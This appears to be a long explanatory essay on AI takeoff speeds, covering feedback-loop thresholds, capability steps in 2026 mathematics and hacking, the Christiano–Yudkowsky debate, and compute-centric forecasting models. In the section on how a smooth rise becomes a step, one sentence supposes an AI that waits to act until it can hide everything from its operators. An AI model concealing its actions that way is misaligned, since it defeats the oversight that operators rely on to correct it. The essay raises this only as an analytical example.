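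That factor of 1.2 is the largest eigenvalue of the table. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a mix of improvements is multiplied each round when its proportions stay the same. If A and B each start with 1, each ends up with 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the mix stays equal and the eigenvalue is 1.2. The table's second eigenvalue, 0.4, is the factor by which a difference between the two laboratories shrinks each round. For a table of any size, improvements amplify when the largest eigenvalue is above one.

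Two laboratories that are each below one are together above the threshold if the product of the two transfers is larger than the product of the amounts by which the laboratories fall short of one. Here 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04, so the pair is above the threshold, and halving both transfers would put it exactly at the threshold. But the learning has to go both ways. If B learns from A and A learns nothing from B, the product of the transfers is zero, and improvements die out however much B copies.

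The two laboratories would cross the threshold only in combination, and A's internal records would contain no sign of the crossing. Someone who studied only A's own loop would measure 0.8 and conclude that AI research was safely below the threshold.

The 2026 feedback model includes two invented scenarios that contrast stronger feedback with greater effort. In an open ecosystem, three research groups are each below the threshold but share improvements freely. Their baseline effort is 20% lower than in the main scenarios, and improvements take half a year to have an effect. In a global competition, effort is 20% higher than in the main scenarios, but improvements spread less evenly and take a year to have an effect. The competition's greater effort gets it to the lower mark first, after 9.0 years compared with 9.75. The open ecosystem then moves from the lower mark to the upper one faster,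 in 2.8 years compared with 4.4, because its stronger connections and shorter delay matter more at that stage.

### Software, chips and the economy as one system

The same test explains why the returns of 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip technology, in the earlier example, add up. Better software and better chips both let a company run more AI researchers. Suppose all of these researchers work on both problems. A doubling of either software or chip technology then adds the same amount of research labour, which leads to 0.7 of a doubling in software and 0.6 of a doubling in chip technology. Each round of improvement is therefore 1.3 times as large as the one before, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.3, the sum of the two returns. The two laboratories' own returns of 0.8 did not add up to 1.6, because only part of each improvement reached the other laboratory.

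The network model by Davidson and colleagues gives the general version of the condition, which covers any number of technologies and includes the economic loop. In the restatement by Cunningham and colleagues, each entry in the table is the percentage increase in the amount one quantity grows per unit of time when another quantity is 1% larger. With a single technology, the eigenvalue in this version is the growth exponent p instead of r, but p and r pass 1 at the same moment.

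Some of these loops don't need better algorithms. Suppose that 10% more capability brings an AI company 5% more revenue, that the company's stock of training compute eventually grows by the same 5%, and that this makes its next model 3% more capable. This loop returns 0.3. Under the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues use, the returns of the revenue and software loops add together, so if the software loop returned 0.8, the total would be 1.1. The company would then be above the threshold of 1, even though neither loop would reach it alone. The revenue loop would still be slow.

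Economies, too, can spend a long time just above the threshold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. But they add that close to the threshold, output could take many decades to take off, compared with six years in their simulation of fully automated software research. The 13% figure depends on a formula in which tasks that only people can do never hold back the rest, although Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important.

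Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) classifies intelligence explosions by how many feedback loops they need. A software intelligence explosion needs only better algorithms and data. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to design better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs AI and robots to build the chips and factories as well. AI will probably take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and the laboratories can generate their own training data. Chip research relies more on specialist knowledge passed from master to apprentice, and chip production needs advanced robots.

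Forethought considers the slowest feedback loops the most likely to be strong enough. Training a leading model takes about three months, whereas fitting new technology into chip factories and printing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. But doubling total hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which puts the return at about one before anyone improves the robots. Scarce raw materials could lower this return, though innovation has made up for such shortages in the past.

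Forethought considers three sequences fairly plausible. In the fastest, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips. In a bumpier one, a software explosion stops after roughly a thousandfold gain, and the chip loops start slowly some time later. In the most gradual, software and chip design together fall short of the threshold, and acceleration has to wait for AI and robots to produce the chips. Progress would at first be about as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024 because of the long delays, even with all three loops running and their combined return above one. The doubling time would fall to months or less only later.

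## The view that a small gain in ability can open many new tasks at once

A takeoff could also begin without a feedback loop, if a small gain in ability past some threshold opened many new tasks at once. People who expect this take most of their evidence from human evolution.

### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument by comparing humans with chimpanzees in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra module for engineering. Many small changes made the human brain three or four times larger, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring. Yet only humans have been to the moon, and Yudkowsky and Soares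 note that after hominids took millions of years to get halfway there, the rest of the trip took two days.

In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, Yudkowsky emphasised how many fields people had entered at once. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and natural selection never trained any animal in those fields. It selected human ancestors for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain could handle those fields too. Because evolution adds only a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can open many fields together.

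Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know where the thresholds for AI are. The threshold for humans may have been communication, abstract thought, or several abilities that each had to be good enough before the combination worked. AI could be missing long-term memory, the ability to keep learning after training, or a new architecture that takes another decade of research. Language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

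This makes the view hard to test. If Anyone Builds It also gives the size of GPT-2 as 1.5 billion parameters and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 of 1.8 trillion, an increase of about a thousandfold in four years. That is five successive fourfold increases, each as large as the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a person's. None of them alone took AI from near-uselessness to doing most human work. Perhaps parameters and brain size aren't comparable, or the threshold is higher, but then it's unclear how much steady progress would be evidence against the view.

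### Whether AI developers would miss what evolution missed

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because "they aren't optimized to be useful". Evolution rewarded chimpanzees for living as chimpanzees, which had little to do with designing tools, so simple changes that would have made them far better at it could go untried for millions of years. What evolution rewards can also change quickly, so skills that had hardly mattered to human ancestors could suddenly become valuable. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the changing selection pressures argument. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early and usefulness to climb gradually.

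Yudkowsky grants that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim for general ability. But he thinks Christiano gives a reason why history might not repeat itself and doesn't work out what curve would replace it. He argues that evolution has shown that in some designs a small change brings wide competence, and that those designs still exist when someone aims at usefulness. For the economic effects to build up gradually, developers would have to find less general but still very valuable methods, and businesses would have to adopt them widely, before anyone found the more general design.

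There was already some evidence of less general methods in 2021. Yudkowsky described OpenAI's GPT-3 as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", meaning that it could handle a wide range of text without being as deeply general as a chimpanzee. In a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he accepted GPT-3 as some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. Later systems have a great many users but still lack abilities that any person has, which also fits Christiano's view better. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about what happens at a higher level of ability. Christiano expected gradual improvement even in advancing AI without human help, while Yudkowsky expected a leap like the one from hominids to humans.

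A comment under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that simple changes that make an animal much better at accumulating culture must exist, or humans probably wouldn't have evolved. It says the disagreement is about whether human developers would overlook the equivalent changes to AI. Companies are searching hard for such changes, which favours Christiano's view. But a language model spends most of its training learning to predict text, and it picks up arithmetic or programming along the way. Christiano wrote that evolution "changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing" and can change extremely rapidly on others, and the same could be true of training on text.

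Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison altogether. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields.) Pope attributes the human leap to culture. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, because genes can't pass it on. Once people could teach each other, each generation could build on what the last had learned. AI training never had this obstacle, since models learn from centuries of human writing and keep what they learn in training. If Pope is right, the leap from chimpanzees to humans came from removing an obstacle that AI mostly doesn't face. The exception might be what a system works out while doing a job, which it may not retain. In that case, the suggestion that long-term memory is the missing piece would deserve more attention than brain size.

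### How a smooth rise becomes a step

Simple arithmetic can produce a sharp rise in success, so the general idea doesn't depend on chimpanzees. Suppose a job has n steps and fails if any one goes wrong. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the job with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps, 95% reliability per step gives a success rate of 0.6%, 99% gives 37%, and 99.9% gives 90%.

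In the next table the error rate per step halves every year, which would be a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

| Year | Errors per step | Success, 10 steps | Success, 100 steps | Success, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 43% | 0.02% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 4% | 66% | 1.7% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 82% | 13% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 98% | 78% | 8% |

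The chance of completing the 100-step job goes from nearly zero to more than half in three years, with no unusual change in the error rate. But the 1,000-step job reaches the same point more than three years later. If there were as many jobs with 10 to 100 steps as with 100 to 1,000, about the same number of new jobs would become feasible each year. The total would then rise steadily, even though the chance of completing each job rose sharply.

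The arithmetic explains why a single task can open suddenly, but not why many would open together. That could happen if the tasks are all about equally hard or all depend on the same missing skill. Error correction is a good candidate. Suppose an AI that gets 5% of steps wrong learns to notice and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes. Its error rate falls to 0.5%, and its success rate on 100-step jobs rises from 0.6% to 61%. Every job of about that length would benefit, whatever the subject.

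The formula is a simplification, because real failures are not independent slips. GPT-5, for example, consistently failed some of METR's tasks. An AI that fails a task every time probably lacks something specific that the task requires, and making fewer random mistakes elsewhere won't help.

A step can also come from how people use a result. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, whose second version was the first one accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. Another example is an AI that wants to act without its operators noticing. It would have reason to wait while it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, and to act once it could hide everything.

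### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about steps of this sort in language models in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. GPT-3's smaller versions, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition, while the 13-billion-parameter version did far better. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

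Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A sum usually earned a point only if every digit was right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time gets a five-digit answer right 8% of the time, and at 90% per digit, that rises to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, arithmetic scores rose gradually instead of jumping. More than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

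This was an important correction to claims about what happens inside the models, but it matters less for takeoff, since someone who needs a sum has little use for an answer with four of its five digits right. Partial credit shows that the skill was growing all along, though it became useful only when the models began to get whole answers right, which is what the strict score measures.

Later work found that scoring does not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. As the loss fell smoothly, performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the loss passed a certain value and then improved, even when the scoring was continuous. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) showed that extra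 training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases, this made it possible to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. At least some sudden gains can therefore be predicted, but only on tasks that someone has thought to test, and a fourfold increase in compute isn't much warning.

### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI produced a much larger step than any in that dispute. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recounts that a few years earlier people were mocking leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply. In mid-2025 AI made news with a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem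 in mathematics. djbinder counted 32 of the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. It solved 63% of the 372 problems in full and special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they estimate very roughly to have cost $100 to $1,000.

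The model seems to have done more than find a single trick, such as searching for counterexamples, that happened to work on many problems. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21%, and the results cover most broad areas of mathematics. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI results than of human results over the past decade.

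The underlying ability had clearly grown a lot since 2025, but there are several reasons why the number of solved problems would rise faster than the ability itself. One is that a long proof is a chain of steps, like the chains in the table. OpenAI's paper on the zeros of the zeta function, which does not prove the Riemann hypothesis, is 199 pages long. A 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. One false step that nobody can repair ruins such a proof, so a small improvement in reliability can determine whether the proof succeeds.

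Mathematicians had also spent decades solving the problems they could solve, so the problems still open were those beyond their reach, some probably only just beyond it. A steadily improving system would get little credit while it caught up with mathematicians, because the problems it could solve already had answers. Once it passed the mathematicians, it would start working through the backlog of open problems. The number of open problems solved could then rise suddenly without any sudden change in the system. This would also explain why so many problems were solved around the same time. If this explanation is right, the pace will depend on further gains in ability once the easier part of the backlog is gone.

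Attention matters too. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too error-prone began experimenting with it after the 2025 Olympiad. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that other models could produce at least some of that earlier set of results when someone pointed them at the same problems. For those problems the missing ingredient was a person who asked. (The comparison is a little unfair to the newer model, since people knew by then which problems were worth trying.)

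The number of problems recorded as solved has always depended partly on how much attention people give them. On a website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 entries changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. But according to Quanta Magazine (2026), some of them had been solved years before and were only rediscovered or verified during that period.

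A cleaner test would give older models the same 4,000 problems and three hours for each problem. Without that test, the available evidence supports the view that ability rose quickly and results rose even faster. During the same months, the Epoch Capabilities Index was somewhat above its earlier trend, but it showed no jump comparable to the one in solved problems.

### Exploiting software flaws

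The underlying skill is easier to see in hacking, because researchers had already been measuring it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Some saw this as the kind of threshold Yudkowsky and Soares describe. For example, *5 Takes on Mythos*, by the blogger foxphilip, called it "a dangerous threshold effect".

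Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means using it to crash the program or take control of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Mythos Preview also often ran code of its choice on the target system, which earlier models had rarely done.

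So the underlying skill did jump moderately. On the old trend, a model this good at exploits would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April. The trend was already steep. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to sophisticated hacking abilities in models throughout 2025 and another notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The change looked larger on long tasks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model continued to improve on self-contained hacking challenges and improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. *Mythos*, by the security company Truesec, describes one of these simulations, a 32-step attack on a fictional company's network that had no active defenders. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

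If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 30% success rate would mean about 96% reliability per step. A model with 90% reliability per step would succeed in 3% of attempts and would probably fail all ten. If it did, an observer would see a model that can't do the task followed by one that can, even though their reliability per step differed by only six percentage points. The real steps surely vary in difficulty, so these figures only illustrate how small a gain in reliability could be enough.

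The number of software flaws found jumped, but the models' skill at finding them may not have. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI says that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, had reportedly already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. This fits the backlog explanation, since earlier tools had already cleared out the flaws that people had missed.

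Mythos Preview did make the search for flaws more practical in other ways. It can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, so experts waste less time on false alarms. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), one user says it finds more with a weak prompt than earlier models did, which needed detailed instructions. That lets more people find flaws with it, even where the best experts gain little.

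### From one field to all fields

AI improved suddenly at both mathematics and hacking in 2026. This is weaker evidence that it crossed a threshold in general ability than sudden gains in two very different fields would be, because results in both mathematics and hacking are unusually easy to check. A program can often check a proof, and running an exploit shows whether it works. An AI that succeeds once in a hundred tries is therefore already useful, because with a hundred independent tries it has a 63% chance of at least one success, and the check identifies which one succeeded. Developers can also use such checks to reward correct answers in training. Business plans and medical treatments are much harder to check.

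If a thousand fields each have a sudden step, but the steps are scattered over twenty years, the whole economy changes gradually. It would change suddenly only if the steps coincided. They might coincide because employers design jobs for people, so many tasks are no harder than a capable person can manage, and an AI that matched people at everything would gain all of those tasks at about the same time. So far, though, AI has developed unevenly, passing mathematicians on some famous problems while still falling short of people at other work, and this spreads the steps out. They would still coincide if nearly every remaining task required the same missing skill, because AI would gain those tasks together once it acquired that skill. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestions about memory and continued learning matter more to their case than the size of the brain.

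A sudden jump in results can also take a long time to affect anything else. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once people understood them.

A step would matter most for takeoff if it came in AI research, since faster research improves AI in every other field. The speed-up from a single step would fade unless the returns to research, r, were above one. But the step could also let AI do the last few research tasks that had still required people, and so make further improvement self-sustaining.

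## The view that takeoff starts gradually and ends very fast

If AI had already been doing most AI research for years, a step in ability that completed the automation of that research would matter less. Christiano expects something like this. In *Takeoff Speeds*, AI contributes more to research and to the economy each year, and growth speeds up gradually before it runs away. The last phase can be extremely fast, but weaker AI has already changed the world a great deal by the time it begins.

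### The four-year doubling

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano similarly expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano claims that AI able to push growth to 100% will come after AI able to push it to, say, 50%, and that the gap will probably be years, not months or decades. He is not confident of this, and has put the chance of a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it at about 30%.

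The factor of four was meant to ensure that a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than anything in history. Daniel Kokotajlo checked this for AI Impacts by looking for times when output doubled in n years without an earlier doubling over 4n years. He found two candidates, both around the beginnings of farming. Christiano doubts the output figures for that period because they are mostly guesses about population, but they suggest that growth has not always accelerated gradually.

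### Why weaker versions should come first

The argument is that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build, so it usually comes first. A slightly worse version of a transformative AI would have almost as large an effect, so the world would already be changing when the full version arrived.

Christiano also argues from investment incentives. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform it, and collect six months of enormous profits. This argument assumes that people are already investing heavily. Christiano explains AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as the result of a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. Christiano expects trillions of dollars to have gone into AI research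 by the time AI is transformative, leaving few easy improvements for a newcomer to find. If total spending instead jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, Christiano would move towards Yudkowsky's view.

Yudkowsky mostly accepts the first part and rejects the second. He argued in 2021 that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Regulation can also make weaker AI nearly useless. If a vaccine takes a day to design and years to approve, an AI that designs it in an hour changes almost nothing. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay on trend until an AI is powerful enough to get around the obstacles altogether.

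Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how long AI would take to go from mediocre to great self-improvement. Christiano says the mediocre kind will come first. Yudkowsky replies that it could come first by five days as easily as by five years, because a reactor behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 1.001 than at 0.999. The reactor does end up in a very different state, but a loop that has only just crossed the threshold can still grow slowly. So the comparison doesn't settle their dispute, which is about how quickly AI research would pass through the slow region.

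Christiano answers that if some AI could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. This assumes someone would have used the earlier system that way. Christiano concedes that a hard takeoff becomes very likely if people can't or won't use AI to speed up AI research and then one day change their minds.

Events since 2021 have fit Christiano's view of the early part of the curve better than Yudkowsky's. Discussing Codex, then a new OpenAI coding model, Christiano predicted that coding assistants would steadily become less crude, and that their income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by either stagnation or a massive leap. Coding assistants did improve step by step, and weaker AI did become a large business long before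 anything world-ending. But income grew much faster than Christiano predicted. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's grew about tenfold a year for several years. All of this is weak evidence about the end of the curve, where the two disagree most.

### Four years, two years, one year

"Slow" in this sense puts little limit on how fast takeoff can end. Suppose output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, with each later doubling also taking half as long as the last. The sum 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … is 8, so the whole series ends eight years after the four-year doubling begins. These points lie on the curve 8/(8 − t), another case of the growth equation with p = 2. The next table compares this curve with a path on which growth settles at one doubling every four years.

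| Years elapsed | Each doubling takes half as long | Every doubling takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 7.5 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 8 | infinite | 4 |

The accelerating path satisfies Christiano's definition because the four-year doubling ends in year 4, two years before the first one-year doubling starts in year 6. But most of the growth comes at the very end, since output takes seven years to grow eightfold and then ten and a half months to grow eightfold again.

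Output on the steady path also completes a four-year doubling before any one-year doubling, because it never doubles in one year. For the first four years, it is slightly higher than on the other path. Both paths therefore get the same result on Christiano's test, although the steady path takes forty years to grow a thousandfold and the other reaches its limit in eight.

How abruptly the takeoff ends depends on how much shorter each doubling is than the one before. If the first doubling took four years and each later one took 80% as long as the last, instead of half as long, the series would last 20 years, and the first doubling to take less than a year would begin almost 16 years in. Christiano has sketched a path closer to halving for AI research itself, in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three.

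The page *Soft-hard takeoff*, on a wiki about AI risk, quotes a similar view that anything like a fast takeoff will probably happen in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". If so, people facing the fast phase would have AI tools, institutions and worries that nobody had at the start, but they might have only months to act.

### Why the word "slow" misleads

Raemon, a LessWrong contributor, argues in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that the term is misleading because people often take it to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. In a smooth takeoff, AI contributes to AI development all along, so a given level of capability may well arrive sooner than if AI helped only near the end. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time.

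Christiano had already written that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner. Yudkowsky called that framing disingenuous because he said it assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date whether takeoff is slow or fast. On his graph, the slow curve starts rising a little before the fast one peaks and reaches the top later.

Both descriptions can be right, because they hold different things fixed. Suppose two forecasters agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2035. The one who expects a smooth takeoff must expect more capable AI in every year before then than the one who expects a jump. Suppose instead that they agree about AI today but disagree about how hard the remaining steps are. Then the forecaster who expects a jump could expect superintelligence in 2030, and the other could expect it later. A smooth takeoff reaches a given level sooner only if the feedback from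 weaker AI saves more time than the jump would have.

### People fill the gaps

Christiano has another reason to expect a smooth start. Suppose science involves 100 kinds of task. When AI can do 5 of them, people do the other 95, and when AI can do 15, people do 85. The work speeds up as AI takes over more of it, but it doesn't pass from people to machines on any single day. Christiano expects AI to overtake people at research when it is about as fast as they are. From then on, the time to takeoff depends on how long AI needs to double its impact, which Christiano put at about a year rather than weeks.

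This smooths the start more than the end. Suppose there are 100 tasks, people can move freely to the remaining ones, and AI keeps up on the automated ones. Going from 5 automated tasks to 15 makes the work about 12% faster, because people spread their effort over 85 tasks instead of 95. Going from 85 to 95 makes it three times as fast, because they concentrate on 5 tasks instead of 15. Automating the last task has the largest effect, since people then no longer limit the pace.

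Christiano expects even that last handover to be mild, because people will by then be adding only modestly to output. He would be right if AI could already do the final tasks nearly as well as people, say at half the speed, but not if AI could not do them at all and all other work was held up until people finished them. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's description does not fit how cars replaced horses or how people dropped out of top-level Go.

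### Why output might not show the ramp

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that the four-year doubling might never appear, even if AI itself advances gradually. It divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. While the AI part is small, even very fast growth in it barely changes the total, as with AI labour in research.

Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and grows fourfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%.

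| Year | AI part | The rest | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | |
| 1 | 4 | 102 | 106 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 105 | 121 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 | 108 | 172 | 42% |
| 4 | 256 | 111 | 367 | 113% |

Output more than doubles in the fourth year. In the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, it grows by only about 67%, so by Christiano's definition this is a fast takeoff. But the AI part of output grows at the same rate throughout. If that part tripled each year instead, output would complete a four-year doubling about two months before the first one-year doubling began.

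Fourfold growth is close to the recent rate for leading AI companies' revenue. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. By around the end of 2031, revenue growing at that rate would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy when Davidson wrote in 2023. The forecasters call this extrapolation somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing industry levelled off, but they give it some weight. Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI adds to output. Still, the example shows that a four-year doubling requires AI to spread through the economy at the right pace as well as to improve gradually. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there may not be time for such a doubling.

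Output could also understate the change. For example, output could be measured by how many fixed baskets of goods the world can afford. If AI makes half the basket ten times cheaper, the world can afford 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the figure rises only to 2.0, because the other half still costs the same.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a simulation based on the gradual view of takeoff in the report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. To avoid the problem with measuring takeoff by output, Davidson measured it as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Tasks are weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating a task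 would be profitable and would take an organisation less than a year if it made this a priority. AI at the 20% threshold could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson thought a 5% threshold would be too low, because a single success such as self-driving cars might reach it, and 50% too high, because the world might already be transformed by then.

The quantity that drives the model is effective compute, the compute in the largest training run adjusted for the quality of the software. It is the product of three things:

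effective compute = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that full automation would need ten thousand times as much training compute as 20% automation, 10³⁶ operations instead of 10³² with 2020 algorithms. He thought the multiple could be anything from ten to a hundred million. The evidence was thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more steps of that size might be enough to go from 20% to full automation, which implies a multiple of nearly a hundred thousand. A comparison of brain size and IQ pointed to a multiple nearer a hundred.

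Davidson first estimated how long the crossing would take if people did all the research. Companies could cover one factor of ten by devoting more of the world's AI chips to a single training run. The other three would come from larger budgets, better chips and better software, at about 0.4 factors of ten a year, so the crossing would take around eight years. In a more careful version with additional bottlenecks, it took 12 years.

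Adding partial automation cut those 12 years to about five. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy, and people concentrate on the rest. In Davidson's formula, automating half the tasks multiplies output by two to eight, depending on how many AIs are running and how much the remaining human tasks limit output. The extra research and money then make effective compute grow faster, which automates more tasks.

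A simple calculation reproduces the size of this effect. Suppose that the crossing from 20% to 100% of tasks would take eight years without AI's help, or two years for each additional 20%. If AI's only contribution is to free people for the tasks it can't do, those four stages take 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 years. The total is 3.2 years, which is 2.5 times faster, the same ratio as in Davidson's simulations. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out both the number of AIs, which speeds up progress, and the growing difficulty of research, which slows it down. But it shows how freeing people for the remaining tasks produces a gradual start and a fast end, since the first stage takes seven times as long as the last even though AI takes over the same share of tasks in each.

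Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. The median is shorter than the five-year best guess partly because the runs include cases where AI is easy to build, in which the gap can't be very large. Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation, because AI would multiply research effort more than tenfold and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

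In a model with no sudden jumps, AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive work to far exceeding human ability in about four years. The blogger Scott Alexander had called this kind of picture slow takeoff, but he withdrew the label in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), comparing such a takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, which is a continuous slope that nobody would want to ski down.

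Some of Davidson's inputs soon looked too cautious. Davidson assumed that software efficiency for training the most capable AI would double every two and a half years, but in 2025 Eth and Davidson estimated a doubling time of about six months for AI software. The 2023 model's median date for full automation was 2043, but the AI Futures Project says the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. The model also left out shortages of training data and the delay between building an AI and putting it to use. Of the two, the delay would lengthen the final phase more.

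### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo works with, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has since built the most detailed successor to Davidson's model. The new model simulates three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a leading company's coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. In the second, AI comes to match the best human researchers in "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research, and progress may or may not keep speeding up.

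The forecasters test this with research taste alone. They assume that research is fully automated, hold compute and coding ability fixed, and ask whether each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes less time than the last. If it does, they call it a taste-only singularity. This resembles the condition that r exceeds one, but it considers only improvements in judgement. Better coding adds little once a company has more code than it can test, but better taste still gets more out of every experiment. Whether a taste-only singularity happens depends on how much better the best researchers' choices are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

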